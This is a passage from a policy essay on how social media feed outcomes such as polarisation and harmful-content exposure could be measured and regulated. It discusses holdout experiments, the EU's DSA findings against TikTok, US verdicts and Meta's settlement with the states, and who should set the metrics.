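Suppose half of users see account A and half see account B. The total correlation is 0 if seeing one account is independent of seeing the other, and 1 bit if every user sees exactly one of them. It is also 1 bit if the same half of users sees both. The score therefore measures how well seeing one account predicts seeing the other, which may have nothing to do with hostility. For example, it would rise if football fans all saw the same clubs' accounts.

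Build Up then ranks the platforms on each score and adds the ranks. Build Up's *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* (2025) gives the results, with the rank for each score in brackets:

| Platform | Attitude | Norm | Interaction | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.52% (2) | 74.58% (3) | 26.9 (1) | 6 |
| Instagram | 0.36% (1) | 77.66% (4) | 31.64 (2) | 7 |
| TikTok | 0.53% (3) | 73.6% (2) | 35.04 (3) | 8 |
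| YouTube | 0.62% (4) | 66.04% (1) | 48.94 (4) | 9 |
| X | 3.83% (5) | 83.02% (5) | 62.48 (5) | 15 |

X clearly comes last, but the order of the others is not reliable. Their attitude scores have overlapping confidence intervals, and although the dataset has 9,773 annotated items across five platforms, Facebook's and TikTok's scores are each based on roughly ten polarising items. One more polarising item on Facebook would probably have swapped those two platforms' ranks, leaving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tied at 7.

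Ranks also make a poor target. X could cut its polarising content by 80 per cent, to 0.77 per cent, and still rank last. A platform could move up without changing anything if a rival got worse. *Very Large Online Platforms* (Banim, 2025) describes the method as adding the scores themselves, but that would put TikTok ahead of Instagram, and the attitude score would have almost no effect on the total because it is so much smaller than the other two.

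The method covers only text, so on TikTok and YouTube annotators read captions, titles, descriptions and comments but did not watch the videos. Build Up justifies this by reporting its attitude scores as minimums, which is reasonable for a single platform. But ranking platforms by these minimums can mislead if researchers miss more on one platform than on another. For example, TikTok could lower its attitude score by hiding comments, without changing any videos.

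Advocates have sometimes claimed more than the figures support. Slachmuijlder, in *How Polarizing Is Your Feed?*, writes that an average Kenyan on X probably spends up to 21 minutes a day on posts that attack identity groups, which would require nine hours a day on X. Users' own reports also don't match the footprint ranking. Facebook has the best footprint, but Build Up found that people using Facebook and X reported more hostility towards other groups than users of other platforms. People choose their platforms, so this doesn't show that Facebook made anyone hostile, but it is evidence against using the footprint as a proxy for hostility.

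Banim suggests using the footprint in risk assessments, on labels like those for energy efficiency, and as the basis of a tax that rises with a platform's score and number of users. Build Up's ranking is too uncertain to support a label or a tax. The attitude score alone, with a larger sample and video included, would be a better candidate. It would still provoke political arguments. Annotators would count "all police officers are dogs" as definitely polarising, and many people who have protested against police violence would object to taxing a platform for showing it.

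### Exposure to harmful content, one item or many

Platforms control what they show more directly than how users feel. A target could therefore limit how often users see a defined kind of content, such as videos that encourage self-harm. Platforms can measure this exposure daily.

Counting individual items can miss harm from many videos taken together. In August 2026, two US senators wrote to TikTok about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. Their letter (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026) cites press reports that TikTok had internally reviewed the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks. Nearly 10 per cent violated TikTok's policies, but 73 per cent, or about 5,500 videos, contained themes such as sadness or personal struggles. A platform could therefore remove everything its rules prohibit and still send a teenager hundreds of bleak videos a day, although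 one case cannot establish what the videos caused.

A better target would measure repeated exposure, for example as the share of users under 18 who see more than 20 videos about hopelessness or self-harm in a day. An average across all users would hide these cases. A company could still improve its score by narrowing the definition of such videos or by using a classifier that misses teenagers' slang. Outsiders would need to set the definition and check a random sample of what young users saw.

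Agreement is also easier on some topics than others. People of most political views would accept a limit on showing self-harm videos to children, but support for a limit on "misinformation" would depend heavily on who decided what was false.

### Duties to test, and a reminder that backfired

A law could require a process, such as testing each major change before launch, instead of an outcome. A platform can always comply, and an auditor can see whether it did. But a platform can also run a poor test, file the report and launch the change anyway.

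Well-meant changes need testing because they can increase the behaviour they are meant to reduce. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a campaign against late-night use of a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, people who could get the boosted videos used the platform 14.75 per cent more late at night and 2.18 per cent more overall than a randomly assigned control group. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

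Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. In their account, the campaign's reminders revealed this interest, and the system then recommended more such videos. The evidence fits this explanation, but it is harder to establish than the rise in use, which the randomized comparison shows directly.

If the target had been the number of sleep reminders shown, the campaign would have counted as a success. A short test of how users reacted to the videos would also have missed the weeks of extra use that followed.

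### Long-term holdouts

A holdout is a comparison group of users whom a platform keeps on an older or alternative version of a feed for a long time. Many platforms already use holdouts privately. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes making them compulsory. Each platform would exempt some users from changes to its recommender system for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. It would publish the aggregate results, and an independent third party would audit the experiment.

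A year-long holdout can reveal the combined effect of changes that are too small to detect separately. Suppose a platform makes 100 changes in a year, each of which lowers users' satisfaction by 0.001 SD. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, testing one of them would require nearly 16 million people in each group. If the effects add up to 0.1 SD, comparing the holdout with other users at the end of the year would require only about 1,600 per group.

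The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), a draft law for US states, would require a platform to publish its measures of "long-term user value" once a year, with results for the holdout group, which is exempt from the platform's changes, and for its other users. The platform would also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor full access. The institute expects publication to change companies' incentives, because a platform would have to reveal if its changes had left users less satisfied than the holdout group.

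The draft leaves the construction of holdout groups to a state's attorney general and does not itself require platforms to choose the group at random. If "other users" included people who had joined since the holdout began, the comparison would mix the effect of the new ranking with differences between new and old users. Platforms should also survey people who have left, because otherwise a change that drives unhappy users away could appear to raise satisfaction.

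Even a well-run holdout only compares this year's feed with last year's, so it could show no effect from a feed that has been harmful for a decade. Testing the existing ranking would require giving some users an alternative feed. Like other trials on individuals, a holdout also misses part of any effect that spreads between users or through what creators post. The platform's models may learn from everyone's behaviour, in which case behaviour on the new feed would gradually change the "old" one.

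The metric is a further limit, because platforms would choose their own measures of long-term user value, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute defines by what users say they want on reflection. The published results could therefore show that users were content without measuring effects on people who don't use the platform. A regulator could require every holdout to include the Neely questions as well. Random assignment would then largely remove the index's main weakness, which is that nobody can tell why a score changed. The questions can also reveal drawbacks that a company would prefer to overlook, as they did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where Stray and colleagues found that less polarising feeds gave users slightly worse experiences.

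### When the control group goes without protection

Keeping people on last year's feed can harm them if the change they miss is a safeguard. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reports that TikTok switched off a feature designed to break up runs of harmful videos for 10 per cent of its US users, about 15 million people. Chase Nasca was one of them. According to an internal document, the company was balancing safety against its ability to measure the effect on daily active users. TikTok said it was deeply committed to users' safety and well-being.

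The control group was also far larger than most questions require. With 15 million people in it, researchers can detect a difference of less than 0.001 SD, but about 80,000 would have been enough to detect a difference of 0.01 SD. TikTok could also have left out minors.

The model bill would let an attorney general exempt changes that prevent direct and immediate harm, if they do not increase engagement or revenue. This would protect users from being denied a safeguard for a year, but without a control group, nobody would learn whether the safeguard worked. The engagement condition is also hard to apply in advance, because a platform would have expected a sleep reminder to reduce use. A short test on consenting adults, stopped early if the control group fares worse, would answer some of these questions with less risk.

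### Proximal targets and distal monitoring

Some outcomes are close to the feed (proximal), such as what a user was shown, and others are far from it (distal), such as trust or polarisation. One attractive proposal is to hold platforms responsible for proximal outcomes and leave society to monitor distal ones. Governments treat air pollution similarly. A factory has to limit its emissions, while public bodies monitor the air and people's health.

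The argument for this division is that a platform should be judged on outcomes that can be attributed to it. TikTok decides how many videos about self-harm a teenager sees, and it can measure within days how a new rule changes that number. It cannot control a country's level of trust, and it would be unfair to fine it for a fall in trust that began with a corruption scandal.

Limits on pollution make sense only because separate research has linked particular pollutants to disease. The link between what feeds show and harm to society is often weak or unknown. In the 2020 experiments with Meta, the chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, with no detectable change in polarisation. But Piccardi and colleagues found that cutting exposure to hostile political posts on X by 91 per cent made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. If the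 effect is proportional, meeting a target of a 20 per cent cut would make people less than half a degree warmer.

Improving a metric can even leave users worse off. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid nearly all toxic posts, users became more anxious and depressed. A platform with a target for reducing toxicity would have reported the same change as a success. The finding still needs replication.

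How much evidence a target needs should depend on what it restricts. Few people would demand evidence of a nationwide effect before asking a platform to stop showing a 13-year-old hundreds of videos about hopelessness in a day. Limits on divisive political posts restrict legitimate argument as well as abuse, so they need much better evidence of a benefit.

Monitoring distal outcomes such as polarisation will not show whether meeting a proximal target benefits people. If polarisation rose while every platform met its targets, the targets might be wrong, or something else might have caused the rise. To find out, researchers would have to randomise people's exposure, measure the effects on them, and repeat the experiments as platforms change. A regulator that adopts a proximal target should pay for these experiments and drop the target if they find no benefit.

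## How regulators and courts decide on platform harm today

Regulators and courts have begun to penalise platforms, although nobody has measured what feeds do to a whole country. They can act without that measurement because they have narrower legal questions to decide. The European Commission considers whether a company dealt properly with risks it could foresee. American courts usually consider whether a company injured a particular person or misled the public.

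### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, including their recommender systems, and from how people use them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing how they rank content.

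Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A platform must therefore consider whether its feed could damage civic discourse even if no study has shown that it does. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for assessing or reducing a risk badly, without showing that the harm occurred. But the law does not specify how to measure civic discourse or well-being, or what level of risk is acceptable. Platforms choose their own metrics, and the Commission judges those choices afterwards.

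Article 40 could eventually supply better evidence. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and a national regulator decides whether the platform must hand it over. The article also covers public data, such as posts and view counts. Researchers could ask for the results of tests a company has already run, but they cannot use Article 40 to run their own experiments because it gives them no power to change anyone's feed. Even public data has been hard to get. The Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that TikTok and Meta were making access too difficult, according to Euronews' *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026).

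### What TikTok's own report measured

If a user lingers on videos about loneliness or dieting, TikTok may recommend more and more of them. Critics call this a "rabbit hole". In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok calls such material "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video follows its rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok rated this risk and what it did about it.

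TikTok rated the risk only as part of a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the whole category medium-high for severity and "likely" for probability, which made the category's overall risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The ratings do not show how much of the risk comes from the recommender system, or whether it is greater for a 14-year-old than for an adult. As Isola notes, TikTok also gives little information about how often it recommends similar videos after a first viewing, or whether the videos become more extreme.

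TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to break up runs of videos on a sensitive theme. The company does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It justifies lowering the rating to medium partly by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos TikTok permits, so counts of removed videos cannot show whether it succeeds.

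Suppose a girl watches 200 permitted videos a day. The numbers below are invented.

| | Weak dispersion | Strong dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Videos about sadness that she sees in a day | 90 | 12 |
| Longest run of such videos | 25 | 2 |
| Self-harm videos that TikTok removes in a month | 400,000 | 400,000 |

Her feed is very different in the two columns, but the number of removals is the same. That number could also rise for unrelated reasons, such as people uploading more prohibited videos. To test dispersion, TikTok would have to count long runs of permitted videos and compare users who have the safeguard with users who don't. It has been able to do this, since it withheld a feature of this kind from about 15 million Americans.

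TikTok also reports how many people use its optional tools, but this does not show whether the tools help. Uptake can also be very low. Internal Meta data that emerged in US lawsuits showed adoption below 2 per cent for some safety tools, and fewer than 1 per cent of young US users had parental supervision turned on, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

### The Commission's findings against TikTok

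The European Commission published three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender system. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss.

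The July findings concerned privacy and safety. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), minors can make their accounts public, so even people without a TikTok account may see what they post.

On 6 November the European Commission issued preliminary findings on rabbit holes in TikTok's "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators studied TikTok's internal records and, advised by specialists in mental health and design, examined about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion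 did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while.

This allegation differs from the older claim that YouTube leads viewers towards extremism, which the audit by Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not support for people who passively follow recommendations. On TikTok, the user's own behaviour starts the sequence, and the Commission alleges that the system keeps it going and that the user cannot easily stop it. A similar audit could test this by giving bots the histories of distressed users and counting how many neutral videos they must watch before the feed returns to normal.

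The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. This is sensible, but it prevents outside researchers from judging how closely the tests resembled ordinary use. TikTok can examine the evidence and has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

All these findings are preliminary, and TikTok can challenge them or offer changes before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. The case may never produce a final ruling. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* reports that TikTok closed another part of the investigation, on advertising transparency, by making binding commitments in December 2025.

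The Commission's case depends on whether TikTok properly assessed the risk and took effective measures against it, and does not require an estimate of how many Europeans became depressed because of the feed. The evidence is weaker for the Commission's proposed remedy, which is for TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced the anger in Twitter feeds, but their study did not test choices between videos about despair, and a lonely teenager might well ask for more videos about loneliness.

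### Legal causation

In the United States, someone who sues over an injury blamed on a product generally has to prove two kinds of causation. *General causation* means that the product can cause this kind of injury, for example that heavy use of a social network can cause depression. *Specific causation* means that it did so in the plaintiff's case. At trial, the plaintiff ordinarily has to show that each is more likely than not.

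California's standard instructions tell jurors to look for a "substantial factor", which is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause, so bullying, a family breakdown and Instagram could all be substantial factors in one girl's depression. In most cases, though, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors therefore have to compare her life with how it would have gone if the company had behaved differently, which nobody can observe for an individual.

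Population studies offer limited help with specific causation. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival at American colleges raised the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent. If 27 in every 100 students are depressed and 25 of them would have been depressed anyway, the chance that a randomly chosen depressed student would not have been depressed without Facebook is 2/27, or about 7 per cent. That chance would exceed half only if Facebook had raised the share above 50 per cent.

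The calculated figure is probably too low, because Facebook may also have deepened the depression of some of the other 25. A plaintiff also differs from a randomly chosen student. She may have used an app for many hours a day since childhood, and her medical records may show that her symptoms began after she started using it and eased when she stopped. Such evidence can persuade a jury even when the average effect is small, but it is easier to misread than a randomised trial because depression often comes and goes for other reasons.

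### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. According to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026), the verdict concerned the design of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies' failure to warn users about risks. The jury awarded $6 million. The companies' motions to overturn the verdict failed, and both have appealed.

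The day before, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The penalty was $5,000 per violation, so jurors did not have to put a value on children's lost well-being. In August a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to reduce harm to young people and capped use by under-18s at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

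The main scientific objection to blaming platforms for an individual's illness is that researchers still disagree about whether social media harms adolescents on average. Twelve jurors seem unlikely to settle the matter after a few weeks of testimony. A verdict also cannot show which feature was responsible. Infinite scroll and autoplay can keep someone watching under any ranking, so the Los Angeles decision does not establish that engagement-based ranking causes depression.

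Plaintiffs do not have to prove that social media harms the average teenager, because a product can seriously injure a few people and leave the average almost unchanged. They also rely on what the companies knew. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes the states' plan to show how Meta designed its apps to be addictive and what it learned about the dangers from its own researchers.

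Internal documents are strong evidence of whether a company misled people. A company that believed its app was harmful and told parents it was safe would have deceived them even if later research proved its employees wrong. The documents are weaker evidence of whether the app caused harm, because employees can misjudge their own product based on limited studies such as Project Mercury, which lasted only a week and had no placebo.

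The verdicts are a small part of the litigation. By August, one federal court in California was handling 3,137 cases brought by families, school districts, states and Native American tribes, according to Bansal. The first school district due for trial, in Breathitt County, Kentucky, settled in May. Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube paid it a total of $27 million. Jury selection for another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in October.

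### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in August, in the second week of a trial. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) divides the states' allegations into deceptive statements about risk, unfair features that induce compulsive use, and the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent. An earlier court order, published by FindLaw, had allowed many of the consumer-protection claims to proceed.

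PPC Land, which compared the public announcements with the agreement, puts the payments at between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. About $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar limits. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the size of the settlement is weak evidence of whether its platforms caused harm. The states were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert. If losing the trial would have cost Meta that much, its expected loss would have exceeded $12.2 billion at any chance of defeat above about 6 per cent.

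Under the agreement, Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, block access between midnight and 6 a.m., and hide like counts. Parents can lift these restrictions. Teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed. Few may do so, since uptake of optional safety tools is low, but Meta must offer the option every 90 days unless teenagers turn off the reminders.

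#### Metrics and monitoring

Meta's obligations include several numerical targets:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| 16- and 17-year-olds whom Meta mistakes for adults | At most 10% within a year, using commercial age checks |
| 13- to 15-year-olds whom Meta mistakes for adults | At most 3% within a year, using commercial age checks |
| Teenagers' reports of harmful content (in English or Spanish) | A decision within six hours in at least 90% of cases |
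| Prompts to pause after 60 and 90 minutes of use | Data on performance, with no numerical target |

Outsiders can check these numbers and Meta can control them, but none of them measures teenagers' mental health. The age targets also cover only teenagers mistaken for adults, so Meta could meet them by treating more adults as teenagers.

One provision requires Meta to keep interrupting repeated exposure to "Sensitive Aggregate Content", such as discussion of weight, fitness or emotional distress. PPC Land mentions no limit on how much of it a teenager may see. An auditor could therefore face the same problem as readers of TikTok's risk assessment in the European case, and have to work out a measure of repetition before judging whether the safeguard works.

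The agreement gives the auditor better access than most researchers have. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can see raw data, internal documents and staff communications, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must prepare a plan to correct it. But the full reports will be confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is therefore unlikely to see the data. The auditor must publish a summary of each report, but the first summary was more than a year away when Meta signed.

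Meta also announced an independent research foundation that would receive data from consenting users. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement or the court's judgment, so the states probably could not enforce that promise.

#### Learning from the settlement

The new limits apply only in the participating states, so researchers could try to compare teenagers there with teenagers elsewhere, before and after the change. The comparison would be difficult because few states are outside the agreement, and New Mexico has its own court-ordered limit. Teenagers may also switch to other apps, as Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), and the study would then measure a change of platform more than a reduction in social media use.

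A better method would be to delay some of the less important measures for randomly chosen teenagers. The prompts to pause would suit such a trial because they might not work, or might backfire as the short-video platform's sleep reminders did. Meta must give the auditor data on how its prompts perform, but the auditor needs a control group to know how long those teenagers would have stayed on the app without them.

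### What each forum had to prove

| Forum | What it had to establish | What it did not have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, on TikTok | Inadequate assessment or reduction of a foreseeable risk | That the feed had harmed anyone |
| Los Angeles jury | That negligence was a substantial factor in a particular injury | That social media harms the average teenager |
| New Mexico jury | That Meta broke consumer law, and how often | A measured injury for each violation |
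| States' case against Meta | Nothing, because Meta settled | – |

The order to reduce harm in New Mexico comes closest to a decision about a population, but it concerns only young people in one state. None of these regulators or courts had to establish that a platform changed trust or polarisation across a country, and no one appears to have used a measured estimate to try to prove such an effect in any case.

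A few cases have come close to addressing harm to society as a whole. In December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly managed risks to elections, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The court cited irregularities including online manipulation of voters, but it did not calculate how many votes this had changed. The Commission does not need to do so either, because under the Digital Services Act it only has to assess how TikTok handled the risk. In Kenya, a court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear a case in which petitioners argue that Facebook's algorithm amplified hatred during the civil war in neighbouring Ethiopia. Their claim concerns killings and threats with identifiable victims.

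American law makes a claim about polarisation especially hard to bring. A private plaintiff needs an injury of her own, but everybody shares the injury of living in a more hostile country. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Plaintiffs in the cases about teenagers try to avoid Section 230 by suing over design, such as infinite scroll, instead of content. That is harder when the alleged harm is political anger, which comes largely from what the posts say.

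### Acting before proof

Courts and regulators have acted before the science is settled, and some scientists think they are right to do so. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (*Science*, 2025), Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that research on technology is too slow to hold companies to account, because the product has changed by the time a careful study appears. They propose a lower threshold for starting to test remedies, which they call "minimum viable evidence". The threshold would fall further if a company obstructed independent research or kept its own safety tests secret.

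This would change companies' incentives. Under a strict standard of proof, a company benefits when there are no good studies, and it holds most of the data that good studies need. If the threshold were lower for secretive companies, ending an inconvenient project such as Mercury would bring intervention closer. The proposal covers only when to begin testing remedies. Imposing a permanent national rule on the same evidence would go well beyond it.

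Some rules can be justified on legal or moral grounds, without evidence about health. Companies should not deceive parents or collect a young child's data without permission, even if no one becomes depressed as a result. A legislature could also decide, as a matter of autonomy, that people are entitled to a feed that does not profile them. A null result in an experiment would not weaken these grounds, but they justify only remedies that fit the wrong. If Meta misled parents, a court has good reason to make it tell the truth, but would need a further argument that a two-hour limit will help before imposing one.

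Critics of intervention worry that weak evidence will be used to justify harmful rules. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the settlement a bad deal for all internet users, especially teenagers (Greene (2026), in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*). Calvert lists other complaints, including that age checks may threaten privacy and anonymity, and that some of the changes would have violated the First Amendment if a legislature had ordered them. Anxiety and depression increased after Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, which suggests that well-meant changes to feeds can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect.

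The disagreement is partly about how much a mistaken rule would cost. In a simple model, a rule is worth adopting if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that a feature causes harm, H is the harm that the rule would prevent if so, and C is the cost of the rule. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that night-time use is damaging teenagers' health, and H is 10 in some common unit. The expected benefit of preventing it is 3. Muting notifications at night might cost 1 and prevent all of the harm, so it would be worth doing at this level of evidence. A complete ban on accounts, with age checks for every adult, might cost 5 and would not be worth doing unless p rose above 50 per cent.

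Under the model, the case for acting early is stronger if the damage is hard to reverse, because waiting for a better estimate of p adds to the harm. The case for running a trial first is stronger if the rule would be hard to undo, as a national system of age checks might be. Better experiments can narrow the range for p and H but cannot fully settle C, because part of C is the value of private browsing or of a teenager's freedom to read what she likes, and Greene and the attorneys general would probably value those very differently.

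## Who should have the authority to choose and judge the metrics

Someone has to decide how to weigh a teenager's freedom to read at midnight against the sleep they lose, and being good at running trials does not give a person any special right to make that decision.

A target for a feed involves three jobs: choosing the goals and how much each one counts, measuring what the feed does, and judging whether the platform has complied. Facebook did all three with its "meaningful social interactions" metric. Choosing goals requires a right to decide for other people, measuring requires statistical skill and access to data, and judging requires independence from the company.

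### Why every index contains a value judgement

It would be convenient if experts could combine all the measurements into one index and simply pick the feed with the highest score. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows the difficulty. On average, the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 SD but worsened users' reported experiences by 0.038 SD. If both figures are exact, an index of the two effects is

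index = w × 0.027 − (1 − w) × 0.038

where w is the weight on polarisation. The platforms' existing feeds score zero.

| Weight on polarisation | Weight on experience | Score of the new rankings | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.0055 | Existing |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | +0.0053 | New |

The order reverses when w passes 58 per cent. Both weightings are reasonable. A larger experiment could change that threshold, but it could not determine whether w should be above or below it.

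Equal weights are not neutral either, because their result depends on the unit. The unit here is the standard deviation, which measures how much participants differ, not how much polarisation matters. If participants' levels of polarisation had varied half as much, the same change in their feelings would have been 0.054 SD, and equal weights would have favoured the new rankings.

Leaving a measure out of an index gives it a weight of zero. Stray and colleagues' survey of values for recommender systems lists about 30, including privacy, entertainment, tolerance and tradition, and an index of two measures leaves out nearly all of them. A research team can avoid choosing weights by publishing each result separately, but a platform has to choose them because it must show people one feed or another.

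### Companies

Platforms now choose and judge the metrics themselves, and American law gives them a strong claim to continue. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those editorial choices to improve the balance of opinions.

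The court struck down neither law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messages. It also did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, regardless of any content standards. A feed that only predicts clicks might therefore have less protection than one designed to favour civil conversation. Few feeds rely on behaviour alone, since platforms also demote posts under their own rules, so the status of engagement-based ranking is unsettled.

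Companies also know their products and can test a change within days. But having a right to edit does not mean their choices are good for anyone else, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason to give engagement too much weight. Owners also have political views. *Civic Information Architecture* (2026), an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes X and Truth Social as explicitly associated with political actors. Switching social networks because of an owner's politics is harder than switching newspapers, because users leave their friends behind.

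*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) warns that even well-intentioned designers can paternalistically impose a vision of social good that the people affected do not share. This warning applies to academics who design "prosocial" rankings as much as to companies.

Meta has given some of its authority to the Oversight Board, which it funds through a trust. The Board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up bind Meta, but its advice on wider policy, including ranking, does not. Users cannot appeal to the Board over how low Facebook ranks their posts. In 2021, when the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, it asked how the news feed had affected the visibility of his posts, and Facebook declined to answer. The Board could not judge whether Meta had met a ranking target if the company can withhold such information, however independent the Board's members are.

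### Users and third-party rankers

People who disagree about what a feed should do could each decide for themselves. A platform can offer several rankings, or let outsiders supply them, as Bluesky does. Users then don't have to agree on how much weight to give each metric, and a government has less opportunity to favour one opinion over another.

Giving users more control over their feeds appeals to people who disagree about regulation. Johnson and Kertai (2026), in *Comments to Australia’s Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, oppose bans on personalised feeds and would rather give users more power to shape what they see. People who want stricter rules for platforms also called for user choice in a debate on a new Council of Europe recommendation, according to Digital Watch's *Platforms’ Accountability to Strengthen the Digital Public Sphere* (2026).

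Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2026 on users' choice of feed. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want a feed of followed accounts or an algorithmic one as their default, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). The requirement to ask matters because only a few per cent of users ever use most of the controls that recommender systems offer, according to Stray and colleagues. They also warn that a control can make users more satisfied even if it does nothing, so someone has to check that users' choices actually change their feeds.

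The algorithm may already have influenced which accounts an existing user follows, so her choice may not be fully independent of it. People may also choose badly for themselves. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse to show dieting videos to someone who wants them, if it can infer that she has an eating disorder and research suggests that the videos would hurt her.

User choice works least well when one person's feed affects others. If someone picks a less hostile ranking, only her own experience gets slightly worse, while most of the benefit may go to the people she would otherwise have insulted. Each user might therefore keep the angrier feed even if a majority would vote to replace it for everyone. The students who would have paid for TikTok to disappear from their campus were in a similar position.

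### Legislatures, regulators and courts

Societies usually deal with effects on other people by passing laws. An elected legislature can claim to act for people without accounts as well as for users, and voters can remove it. It can also force a company to hand over data or change its product.

A government could use a target for public opinion to protect itself, even if the rule named no party. Suppose a ministry orders platforms to reduce affective polarisation by 5 per cent before an election. Opposition parties have to persuade voters that the government is bad, so the easiest way for a platform to comply might be to demote those parties' angriest posts. A target for trust in government would be worse, because a platform could meet it by hiding reports of corruption.

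In the United States, the reasoning in *Moody* would probably rule out such targets. European human rights law leaves legislators more room, because it allows restrictions on expression that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Digital Watch reports that the Council of Europe's recommendation shifts attention from content to duties such as transparency, due process and access for researchers. This approach is safer because a rule that requires a platform to publish its tests gives a minister much less influence over which opinions people see.

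An independent regulator puts some distance between politicians and decisions in individual cases, though how much depends on who appoints its leaders and pays for it. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, also proposes the EU's laws and has political aims of its own.

Courts protect dissent better, because they can strike down a target and must give reasons that a higher court can review, but they are poorly placed to choose a target themselves. The New Mexico court's cap on teenagers' use is 50% higher than the default limit in Meta's settlement with other states, and neither figure came from an experiment comparing the two. Courts also must wait for someone to bring a case, and they hear from the parties rather than from everyone whose feed would change.

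### Expert panels

In 2023 researchers founded the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a non-profit organisation based in Zurich. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. Such a panel can weigh conflicting studies more carefully than a judge or minister can, and it can work across borders.

The IPCC also shows the limits of an expert panel's role. Governments, not scientists, agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. They then asked the IPCC to report on the consequences of that much warming and compare them with the consequences of 2 degrees. An expert panel on feeds could similarly estimate how each ranking affects polarisation, news knowledge and mood, and leave the choice between rankings to others.

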